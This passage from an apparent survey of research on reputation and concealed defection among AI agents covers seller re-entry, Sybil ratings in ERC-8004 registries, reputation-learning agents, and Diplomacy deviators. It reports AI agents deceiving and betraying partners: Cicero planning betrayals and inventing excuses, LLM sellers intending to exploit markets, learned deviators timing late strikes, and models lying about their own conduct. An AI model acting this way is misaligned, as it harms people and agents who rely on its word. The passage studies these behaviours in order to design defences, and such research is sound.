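The proof assumes that sellers are rational, act alone, never pose as buyers, and always have more honest sales to make. It also assumes that buyers report honestly, that sellers can deliver whenever they want to, and that costs are a constant share of the price. The calculation values a dollar next year the same as a dollar today. A supplier that is about to leave has no further honest sales to make, so the guarantee does not cover it. A seller whose business has stopped growing accumulates more trunits than it needs, and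 it can spend the excess on cheating without losing any future trade.

Re-entry is the bigger problem. A new seller has no trunits and can't earn any without selling something, so the operator has to give it some. If every new account comes with two trunits, a fraudster can steal $2,000, open another account and do it again, making $100,000 from fifty accounts. Cheats in the simulation made 292% of the honest profit this way, even though Trunits had reduced the profit from random cheating to zero.

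### The cost of cheap names

A bad score deters an agent only if the agent has to keep it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) ask how much cooperation a community can sustain when anyone can change names for free. In their model, a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and new players replace a fixed share of the population each round.

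If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who recently defected without good reason, and almost nobody defects. If players can change names freely, a defector can come back as a newcomer, so the threat of losing others' cooperation disappears. The community can restore that threat by having established players defect against newcomers part of the time, and newcomers have to put up with it. A defector who changes names then loses as much as it gained by defecting.

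When a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then earns roughly nothing on average in its first round, and the population's average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. The loss is small overall, but it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. For example, distrusting newcomers only after a round in which someone misbehaved would help little, because in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

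An entry fee can replace the dues without wasting anything, because the money goes to someone else. But a fee large enough to deter wealthy cheats may keep out poorer honest players. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose identifiers that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs a new identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players can verify the signature, but nobody can link the identifier to the person. Players without one can still take part, but others will not trust them.

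This would stop re-entry, but it would not stop a player from defecting before it leaves for good. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know in advance when they will leave, and note that defection before a planned exit is a separate problem. For AI agents, the intermediary would also have to issue identifiers to owners instead of individual agents, since an owner can create any number of agents.

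*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies the same reasoning to markets for AI agents. In their model, a better and longer record attracts more business, which gives an agent more to lose by cheating but also more money to take. At any time, the agent can take part of the money entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if starting again is slow or expensive enough.

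In the components example, with δ = 0.98, the supplier would gain 100 points from the theft and lose 98 points of future trade if it could never return. If it can instead open a new account and rebuild its reputation in 20 rounds, earning nothing in the meantime, it loses only about 33 points. It then gains by cheating on any order more than 16 times the normal size, compared with 49 times if it could never return. If the supplier has already built up a second account, it loses almost nothing.

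Gatta and colleagues consider requiring agents to stake money that they forfeit if they cheat. A stake of just over 2 points would have made the theft unprofitable for a supplier that could never return. A supplier that can rebuild in 20 rounds would need a stake of more than 67 points, and one that is leaving anyway would need more than 100. Staking works even when agents can easily get new identities, but the stake has to cover nearly everything the agent could gain. It also makes business more expensive for honest agents, who have to tie up the same amount of money.

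### Reputation registries for AI agents

Developers are building public registries where AI agents can look up strangers. In *ERC-8004* (2025), De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed a standard for three registries on Ethereum or compatible blockchains. One gives each agent an identifier, one collects feedback, and one records independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone can register an agent without permission. The identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026, but in October *AgentValve* (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard.

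Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted about 173,000 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. They found no live registry for independent checks on any of the three blockchains.

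The ratings were even less reliable. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The contract prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. A rating costs between a quarter of a cent and six cents to submit. On each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. The contract also accepts extremely large numbers, so one extreme rating could reduce the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 ratings.

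An attack in which one party poses as many is known as a Sybil attack. To look for such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged groups of reviewers with the same original funder:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
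| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Accounts with the same funder may still have different owners, because a platform might fund accounts for many unrelated users. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money as a result. There was little to steal, since the typical agent on Base whose payments they could trace had received 70 cents in total.

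They recommend using the median rating instead of the average, among other changes. A median resists a few extreme ratings, but only while fewer than half of all ratings are fake, so it would not help on BNB Smart Chain or Base if the flags are mostly right. They also suggest requiring proof of payment with each rating. This would raise the cost of fake reviews, although a seller could still pay itself from another account and lose only the transaction fees. Their proposal to limit the influence of each funder or owner, instead of each account, more directly addresses the problem of one party rating from many accounts.

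*AgentValve* limits the influence of fake accounts differently, using a network in which agents decide how much trust to extend to one another. A defector can create any number of accounts that vouch for each other, but this does not increase the total trust that honest agents have extended to the group, so ten thousand fake reviewers would have no more influence than one. However, a concealed defector that has earned honest agents' trust through real deliveries can still use all of it.

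An agent registered on several blockchains could also shed a bad record by dropping the registration that carries it and linking a new one. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would attach penalties to a central identity so that they remain when registrations change. To escape them, the defector would have to abandon the central identity too, along with any good record it had built up.

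Defectors may also be able to buy a good record. Under the later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay with the token. The ability to sell an identity could also encourage honesty. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers stay honest until they leave, because they can then sell their good name. But that model relies on private sales, and ERC-8004 transfers are public. A cautious customer can therefore disregard ratings from before a transfer, which would also lower the price a departing owner could get.

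### Identity when agents can be copied or replaced

Even if a registry gave each owner one permanent identifier, it would still be unclear what a reputation record describes. The same person normally runs a human seller's account from year to year. An AI agent, however, consists of a model, stored memories, instructions and a cryptographic key that proves control of the account, and its owner can change or copy each separately.

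*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a continuing agent by its authorised line of succession. Two copies may have identical memories and answer every question about themselves the same way, but only the one authorised to continue counts as the same agent, while the other is a replica or a descendant. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps to its declared identity when developers replace its underlying model. It distinguishes this behavioural identity from cryptographic identity, which concerns whether two runs belong to the same account holder. An agent could meet either paper's standard for identity and still cheat its next customer.

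The kind of identity that matters depends on what the buyer wants from the record. If the buyer wants to predict how the supplier will act, the model and its instructions matter most. Twenty deliveries by one model are weak evidence of what its replacement will do, even if the key and memories are the same. If one copy of an agent cheats, buyers should become more suspicious of every other copy, including those with spotless records. If the buyer instead wants the supplier to have something to lose, the owner who profits from a betrayal must also suffer the consequences.

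Copying also makes reputation lag more dangerous. A hundred copies of a trusted supplier, all using its key, could each take payment for a $100,000 order before the first buyer reports a missing delivery, and every buyer would see the same excellent score. Requiring a separate deposit for each order would limit the losses.

Replacing a model is harder for buyers to notice than selling an account. ERC-8004 publicly records when an identity is transferred, but an owner who keeps the account and installs a different model doesn't have to declare the change.

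## How agents learn whom to trust

Trust models such as Beta and TRAVOS apply a formula that a designer chose in advance, and a defector that knows the formula can plan around it. Agents can instead learn from experience how to judge others and act on those judgements. Researchers have built several such systems, mostly to test whether selfish learners end up cooperating, but hardly any of the experiments included a concealed defector.

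### Learners that ignore reputations

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) begins with an easy case, in which the designer supplies the judging rule and agents only have to learn to use it. The rule, called stern judging, labels an agent good if it has just cooperated with a good partner or defected against a bad one, and bad otherwise. Ten agents met at random, and an agent that cooperated lost 1 point while its partner gained 5. Each agent used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation.

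Models in which agents copy whoever is doing well predict about 70% cooperation under these conditions. The Q-learners cooperated barely more than they did under a useless rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when the benefit of cooperating was ten times the cost, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

Stern judging makes cooperation stable once agents practise it, but universal defection is also stable, and the learners ended up defecting. They start out acting almost at random, so early labels barely predict how anyone will behave. Each learner also treats the others' behaviour as fixed. Cooperating immediately lowers its payoff by 1 and brings no benefit until other agents start rewarding good labels, which they haven't yet learned to do. Once everyone defects, a good label brings no benefit. The agents also keep exploring, with a one in ten chance of choosing at random each round,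 which adds noise to the labels.

One of the two solutions Anastassacos and colleagues found was to add agents with a fixed strategy of cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones. When these agents made up 20% of the population, the learners reliably switched to the same strategy. That figure is consistent with the payoffs. An agent gives up 1 point to earn a good label and gains 5 if its next partner is one of the fixed agents, so earning the label is worthwhile if they make up more than a fifth of partners.

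The second method based part of each agent's reward on how its strategy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, because some agents came to treat "bad" as the label to reward. With both methods together, fixed agents had to make up only 5% of the population for cooperation to reach 90%.

Cooperation was much harder to reach when the agents also had to learn how to judge each other. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent labelled both players and received no reward for judging well. Even when half the population was fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80%. The learners then usually settled on labelling each agent by its latest action, which is image scoring with a memory of one round.

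Every fixed agent in these experiments was an honest reciprocator. A concealed defector would have been able to restore its good label easily. Under stern judging, an agent that betrays a good partner loses 5 when its next partner refuses to help, then regains its good label by cooperating once. If one encounter is worth more than five times the usual amount, the agent gains more from betrayal than it loses, and it can betray again whenever another such encounter occurs.

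Even when reputation is based on a long record, an agent with a high score can defect many times and still rank above others. In their experiments, Dasgupta and Musolesi kept a lifetime total for each agent, in the style of image scoring, so an agent with 100 points could defect fifty times before its score fell to that of an agent with 50.

### Ratings that change an agent's rewards

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn both tasks without any fixed reciprocators. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent two small neural networks. In the experiments, 400 agents sat on a square grid and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Training repeats these steps:

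1. The agent's dilemma policy takes in its own reputation and its neighbours' reputations, and chooses one action to play against all four.
2. Its evaluation policy takes in what the neighbours did and how others have rated them, and gives each neighbour a rating between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives.
3. The dilemma policy learns from a reshaped reward, r × (β + (1 − β)P), where r is the agent's payoff from the game, P is its reputation, and β sets how much of the payoff is safe from bad ratings.
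4. The agents play again with their updated dilemma policies. The evaluation policy then learns which ratings led neighbours to behave in ways that benefited the rater, with a penalty for disagreeing with other raters.

Suppose β is 0.5, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1, and defecting against a cooperator earns 1.3. A cooperator with a perfect reputation learns from its full reward of 1, but a defector with a reputation of zero learns from only 0.65. Ratings can therefore make cooperation the better choice.

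The table shows how often agents cooperated after training. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0 in both games.

| | Defector gets 1.1, victim −0.1 | Defector gets 1.3, victim −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputations | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agents see reputations, but rewards are unchanged | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Cooperators nearly always decline at first, because agents have not yet learned to rate defectors badly. They survive in clusters, where most of their neighbours also cooperate, and spread once the ratings improve. Their survival also depends on the temptation to defect. Ren, Li and colleagues raised the defector's payoff from 1.30 to 1.37 while keeping the victim's at −0.33. As the defector's payoff rose, agents found it harder to recognise cooperators, and cooperators earned less until they died out. A little pressure to agree with other raters helped cooperation,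 but with a defector's payoff of 1.37, cooperation was lowest when agreement counted as much as the rater's own payoff.

LR2 reshapes the reward that agents learn from, so it depends on every agent using the reshaped reward. A supplier agent that another company trained to maximise that company's profit would not use it. The second row of the table shows the results in the harder game when no agent used it. Ren, Li and colleagues did not test a group of LR2 agents with one selfish agent among them, but the others would have little defence because each agent plays the same action against all its neighbours. It cannot defect against one defector without also defecting against three cooperators.

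### Learning to judge from payoffs alone

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out another flaw in LR2. It multiplies losses as well as gains by reputation, so a reputable agent that cooperates and gets betrayed learns from a larger loss than a disreputable one. Their method, COOPER, does not modify rewards.

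A COOPER agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every agent in the population. Before each encounter, a gossip module combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours in a social network. A policy then chooses an action based on the combined scores and what the agent observes. Afterwards, an experience module revises the partner's score using the pair's last two encounters. The agent trains all three parts together to increase its payoff, so it learns to score others in ways that lead to better-paying decisions. An extra training term pulls the gossip module towards the average of the neighbours' scores.

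Groups of ten COOPER agents learned to cooperate on every type of network tested, while ordinary learners without reputations ended up defecting. Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation considerably, and without the experience module cooperation never emerged. The gains were modest in the grid-based coin-collecting game.

The partners in the other tests all followed fixed rules. Some always cooperated, some copied their partner's last move if its reputation was good enough, and some defected unless its reputation was high. None planned a betrayal, but the COOPER agent came closer to doing so. In a mixed group, it cooperated reliably with partners that responded to its reputation and somewhat less with those that cooperated unconditionally. Song and colleagues report that it was exploiting the unconditional cooperators, but didn't defect against them all the time because that would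 have damaged its reputation. So an agent that learns to value its reputation may also learn which partners it can exploit without badly damaging that reputation.

The way COOPER agents learned to judge each other is also less reassuring than their rate of cooperation. On networks with a few well-connected hubs, agents with few connections cooperated after every recent history except mutual cooperation, after which they cooperated only some of the time. If gossip did not change this response, these agents would always cooperate with a partner that defected every time. The tests among COOPER agents included no outside defector, so they do not show whether this would happen.

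### Language models that remember

A language-model agent can form judgements without training by writing down what it thinks of a partner and reading the note before they next meet. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, RepuNet, with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner, gives it a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay connected. It also updates a description of its own reputation and may gossip about the partner to others. The table shows cooperation at the end of three scenarios: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and investments that a trustee could keep instead of sharing as agreed.

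| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Some agents began with selfish instructions and others with public-spirited ones, but none had the goal of earning trust in order to betray it.

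More memory isn't always better. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), some language models cooperated most when they could recall no more than about five past rounds, and less as their memory grew longer. Too much history seemed to slow the recovery of trust after a defection. But a short memory also lets a con-man of the kind Salehi-Abari and White describe wait until each betrayal is forgotten.

Language-model sellers can find the weaknesses of a reputation system without being told to look for them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed sellers for signs that they intended to manipulate a market where reputation was the only safeguard. It found signs of intent to exploit the opening rounds, when buyers had little feedback, at a rate of 43%. The rates were 23% for value imbalance and 16% for reputation lag, two of the attacks that Kerr and Cohen simulated. These rates measure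 intent, but the sellers' actions followed a similar pattern.

The clearest test of how agents learn whom to trust when some will betray them uses the party game Avalon. Each player is secretly on a good or an evil team. The players repeatedly choose some of the group to go on a mission, and in a five-player game one evil member can make the mission fail. Good wins if three of the five missions succeed, unless an evil player then identifies Merlin, the good player who knew who was evil. An evil player therefore has a reason to let early missions succeed, so that the others will choose it again. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games between copies of GPT-5.1. In most of them, the players learned everyone's role at the end and carried written impressions of each other into the next game.

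In one series of 50 games, Ellawela ranked five players by how many favourable words the others had used about them in the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the top two joined 46% more approved teams than the bottom two. The gap was still 38% excluding the times players chose themselves.

This trust had little to do with who was safe to choose. Ellawela assigned roles at random for every game, so a highly regarded player was as likely as any other to be evil in the next one. The good opinions may also have reflected luck, since a player that drew good roles early would have collected more praise. The others called one player "straightforward" 28 times after games in which it was good, and only once after a game in which it was evil.

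Evil players more often built trust before betraying it when they used more reasoning effort. With medium or high effort, they let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one in 9 of 12 games. With low effort, they did so in none of the 6 matching games and in 27 of 76 others. One player let two missions succeed before sabotaging one. The prompts told evil players to deceive and to appear trustworthy, so the models did not come up with deception themselves, but they did choose when to sabotage.

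One player warned in the thirty-fifth game that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", and another suggested choosing a fresh pair instead of the usual trusted one. Memory may still have helped the good side overall. Evil won 40 of 60 games when players remembered earlier games and 48 of 60 when they did not, though the difference could be chance. Ellawela did not report whether highly regarded players won more often when they were evil, which would show how much their reputations helped them.

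Agents can also track whether others do what they say. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours, and drew on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. Each turn, the agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone. In some runs, they saw how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

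Showing this record reduced the share of runs that ended in collapse from 13% to 0%. When agents had no explicit permission to lie, the share of the resource left at the end rose from 40% to 54%. But they attacked and lied about as often as before. The record did reduce backstabbing, in which an agent announces peace and then attacks, though this made up no more than about 2% of announcements in any condition.

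The record counted every mismatch between words and actions, including empty threats. An agent that often threatened attacks but never carried them out would therefore look less reliable than one that kept its word for thirty turns and then attacked a neighbour after promising it peace.

### Gossip and false reports

Second-hand reports could help where an agent's own experience is misleading, but only if they include warnings, because a buyer gains little from more praise for a supplier that already has a perfect record. About 90% of the gossip in RepuNet was positive, which may be why removing gossip made so little difference.

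Reports can also be lies. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that almost all models and experiments assume gossip is honest, although people often lie or exaggerate to manipulate others. Dasgupta and Musolesi make the same assumption. The assumption matters because when Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) added deceptive strategies to a model population in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, agents no longer agreed on who was good, and cooperation collapsed. An experiment with people, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, found that gossip's effect depends on why people pass it on.

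*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can cope with false gossip. In the main game, no two agents met more than once, so only reputation could make helping worthwhile. After each encounter, the recipient told the whole group what its partner had done, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Four reasoning models never cooperated without gossip, but cooperated 69% to 100% of the time with it.

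Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and ignored accusations that didn't match it. In another test, agents could report on their own conduct. Strong reasoning models mostly stayed honest, while some weaker ones defected and claimed to have cooperated, which lowered their earnings in the long run.

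These attackers defected from the start, so honest agents' experience of them agreed with the honest reports. The same check can discredit the victims of a concealed defector. Suppose the defector has treated nine agents well and then betrays a tenth. The tenth agent's warning contradicts the other nine's own experience, so it looks to them like the false accusations they have learned to ignore. TRAVOS buyers made a similar mistake when they discounted true reports in Kerr and Cohen's market.

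The reasoning models' cooperation also depended on the prospect of future rounds. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, these models mostly refused to cooperate, even with gossip. Theory predicts this for selfish players who know which round is last.

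## Broken agreements and retaliation in the game of Diplomacy

The attackers in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment defected from the first round, which made them easy to identify. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind studied a harder case, an agent that works out the best moment to betray partners who will retaliate. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. Equally strong units block each other when they try to enter the same province, so players often need support from someone else's units to advance. Players negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. Only one player can win outright, by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, so the members of every alliance eventually have a reason to break it.

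### Contracts that agents keep or break

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that played well but could not communicate. The agents had learned by imitating human games and then by trial and error, and they could estimate each player's chance of winning from any position. The researchers then gave them a way to agree on contracts.

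A contract restricts the moves two players may make on the next turn. It is a pair of sets (Rᵢ, Rⱼ) containing the moves still allowed to players i and j respectively. A player breaks the contract by choosing a move outside its set. The experiments used two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, neither player may attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Under a joint plan, the two players specify every move each will make.

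An agent decides what to sign by simulating the next turn. It proposes peace if its estimated chance of winning is higher with the contract than without it. For joint plans, it looks for the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. A deal that adds 4 percentage points to one player's chance of winning and 1 to the other's scores 4, while one that adds 2.5 points to each scores 6.25, so the agent prefers the more equal deal, which the other player is also more likely to accept.

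Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding. Agents that negotiated joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often as agents in the same games that did not negotiate, and agents that negotiated peace won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, because each had more potential partners.

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated of these deviators assumed that its partner would keep the contract. It compared its best move overall with its best move under the contract, and broke the contract whenever the first looked even slightly better. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. They were helped by victims that never responded to betrayal and kept signing contracts with players that had just betrayed them.

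### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. An agent using either one negotiates normally until a partner breaks a contract with it, then changes how it treats that partner for the rest of the game. Moves are public, so every player can see who broke a contract.

The milder defence is to refuse any further contracts with the violator. The other is to sanction it. A sanctioning agent i chooses moves that maximise

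Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the violator's, and α sets how much weight it puts on harming the violator. If α is 0, it does not sanction at all. If α is very large, it will ruin its own chances to stop the violator from winning. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose one move would leave the sanctioning agent with a 20% chance of winning and the violator with 25%, while another would leave them with 18% and 15%. The first scores −5 and the second scores 3, so the agent gives up 2 points of its own to take 10 from the violator.

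This works better when more players do it. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators (at least four of the seven players), each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent. Refusing further contracts also greatly reduced the advantage of deviating, but deviators could still have an advantage when few players refused. Sanctions take more resources as deviators become more common, because an agent betrayed by several players has to fight all of them at once.

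Neither defence uses reputation. Each agent responds only to violations of its own contracts, so a player that has betrayed one agent can still make deals with the others.

### A defector that learns when to strike

A deviator that breaks contracts for any slight gain provokes retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a learned deviator, which is a concealed defector in the full sense. It keeps every contract until a turn when two conditions hold:

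1. **The gain is large enough.** Breaking the contract would raise its chance of winning by more than a set threshold.
2. **Retaliation would be weak enough.** A measure of its rivals' power to hurt it is below a second threshold.

The second measure is either the strongest contract partner's chance of winning or the combined chance of all the other rivals, whichever is smaller. Suppose the deviator has a 60% chance of winning, its strongest partner has 10%, and the other players have 30% between them. The measure is 10%, because the partner is too weak to do much. If the chances are 45%, 50% and 5% instead, the measure is only 5%. The partner is now strong, but it is also the deviator's only serious rival and would probably attack anyway, so the deviator loses little by provoking it.

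The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each. Every game had one learned deviator and six sanctioning agents. The table shows how the deviator behaved with the most successful thresholds.

| | Peace contracts | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the strike | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a strike | 101 turns | 110 turns |
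| Games won after a strike | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Overall advantage over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The deviator won just over half the games in which it broke a peace contract, whereas seven equal players would each win about 14%. Breaking the contract may not explain this success, because the deviator waited until its rivals were weak and was probably often ahead already. It kept its contracts in most games, and over all games with peace contracts it won only 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent. If every game has one winner, this is the difference between winning about 14.5% and 14.3% of the time.

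The true advantage of these thresholds may be even smaller, because the best of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. But this deviator considered only two features of the game, and a concealed defector that could plan its betrayal more flexibly might gain more than 1.7%.

Kramár and colleagues emphasise how honest the sanctions made the deviator. Although nothing in its design favoured honesty, it kept about 499 of every 500 contracts when it used the thresholds with which it won most often.

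But the few betrayals that remained were late and well timed. The sanctions changed when the deviator betrayed its partners but did not make it less willing to do so. A trust model that counted kept contracts would have given it a nearly perfect score until the betrayal. An agent that plays thousands of games can ignore a disadvantage of 1.7%, but the components buyer could lose $100,000 in a single betrayal. The supplier's situation also met both of the deviator's conditions for betrayal, since the gain was large and a buyer cannot retaliate against a closed account.

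Human players also sometimes keep their promises until a crucial moment late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest this may be because Diplomacy's designer made betrayal profitable when the victim would struggle to respond. The 99.8% figure therefore depends partly on the game, and agents might keep more or fewer of their agreements in other settings.

### Why sanctioning may not last

The sanctioning agents retaliated because their designers had programmed them to. Retaliating in Diplomacy can ruin an agent's own chance of winning, so an agent designed only to win might prefer to accept its losses and concentrate on another rival. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player using grim trigger loses nothing by carrying out its threat, because once both sides expect permanent defection, defecting is its own best move.

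Kramár and colleagues examined what might happen if agents could learn whether to keep contracts and whether to sanction. They found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its behaviour. One agent could gain slightly by breaking contracts late in the game, as the learned deviator did. If more agents did so, sanctions would put the agents imposing them at a greater disadvantage, and some could gain by leaving the punishment to others. With fewer sanctions, breaking contracts would become even more advantageous. Sanctions could also weaken if every agent kept its contracts, because an agent that had stopped sanctioning would do as well as one that would still retaliate, and so would have no reason to relearn sanctioning.

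Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents or using a reputation system might prevent this erosion. Either would give a deviator something to lose after the last turn of a game. But a concealed defector could then behave honestly in many unimportant games and betray its partners in a valuable one, as sellers do in the value imbalance attack.

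### Cicero's promises

Kramár's agents could only exchange formal contracts. In the same week of December 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, presented Cicero, a system from Meta that negotiated with people in ordinary English. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league and averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents. On each turn, it worked as follows:

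1. A planning program predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and their messages, and chose moves for Cicero.
2. A language model wrote possible messages that matched those moves.
3. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan, or gave away information that would hurt Cicero.
4. The planner updated its plan whenever Cicero sent or received a message. At the end of the turn, Cicero played the latest version.

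The designers also trained Cicero to connect messages with moves, using examples in which human players seemed to be telling the truth. They described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". But this process only made each message match Cicero's plan at the time of sending. Cicero could change its plan afterwards without telling anyone, and it did not account for how a broken promise would affect its relationships later in the game.

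In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) found several clear betrayals in the transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Because Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise, Park and colleagues argue that it had not simply changed its mind. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

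Gaps in the safeguards may explain some of this. In a test by Bakhtin and colleagues, the filter for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan caught only 65% of them. The planner also chose Cicero's moves only for the current turn, so a promise about how it would respond to a later attack could be hard to check against the plan.

Even when Cicero's safeguards worked, they could help it mislead people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop the system. When Cicero planned to attack an ally, every honest message would reveal the attack, so the filters rejected them all and Cicero went silent. If it had upset an ally whose help it could still use, it would often apologise on the next turn and claim it had not seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra recalls that this worked surprisingly well unless Cicero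 tried it repeatedly on the same person.

An agent can also mislead without sending messages. Zijlstra once played against Diplodocus, another Meta system, in a version of Diplomacy that forbids communication. After an early hostile move, Diplodocus repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this had no tactical use, which Zijlstra took as an offer to cooperate. When Zijlstra began working with it and left some territory exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

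*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined how often Cicero broke its promises in 24 new games with people, who knew that an AI was playing. Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers used software to compare what players said they would do with the moves they made. It flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. Yet people suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people.

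These figures suggest that Cicero broke its word less often than people did, but the software used to detect broken commitments was unreliable. Only about half the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also checked only specific moves, so it could miss a player who promised a lasting alliance and then betrayed their ally.

People lied to Cicero more often than they lied to each other. Players labelled their own messages as they sent them, and judging by those labels, about 5% of messages to Cicero were deliberate lies, compared with 2% of messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge. If that explains the difference, an agent that does not retaliate may attract more deception, although people may also feel less guilty about lying to a machine.

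Cicero had some protection against lies because its planner considered whether a player would benefit from breaking a promise. In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero was fighting England and proposed a truce. England agreed to withdraw if Cicero moved its armies away from the coast. Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable if England was lying.

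### Disarmament in Welfare Diplomacy

Ordinary Diplomacy rewards betrayal because one player's success comes at the others' expense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules so that everyone can do well. At the end of each year, players score one point for each supply centre they control beyond their number of military units, so a player with five centres and two units scores three. The game lasts a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own total. All seven players can score highly by disarming, but a player that disarms is easier to attack.

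Mukobi and colleagues proved that selfish players can sustain disarmament in a simplified version of Diplomacy if they punish anyone who rearms. Everyone disbands their units at the end of an agreed year, and if one player rebuilds, the others take its supply centres. The earlier they disarm, the more everyone scores. But the arrangement can fail if they disarm two years before the game ends, because a player that rearms has time to capture enough undefended centres to profit, and the others don't have enough time to retaliate.

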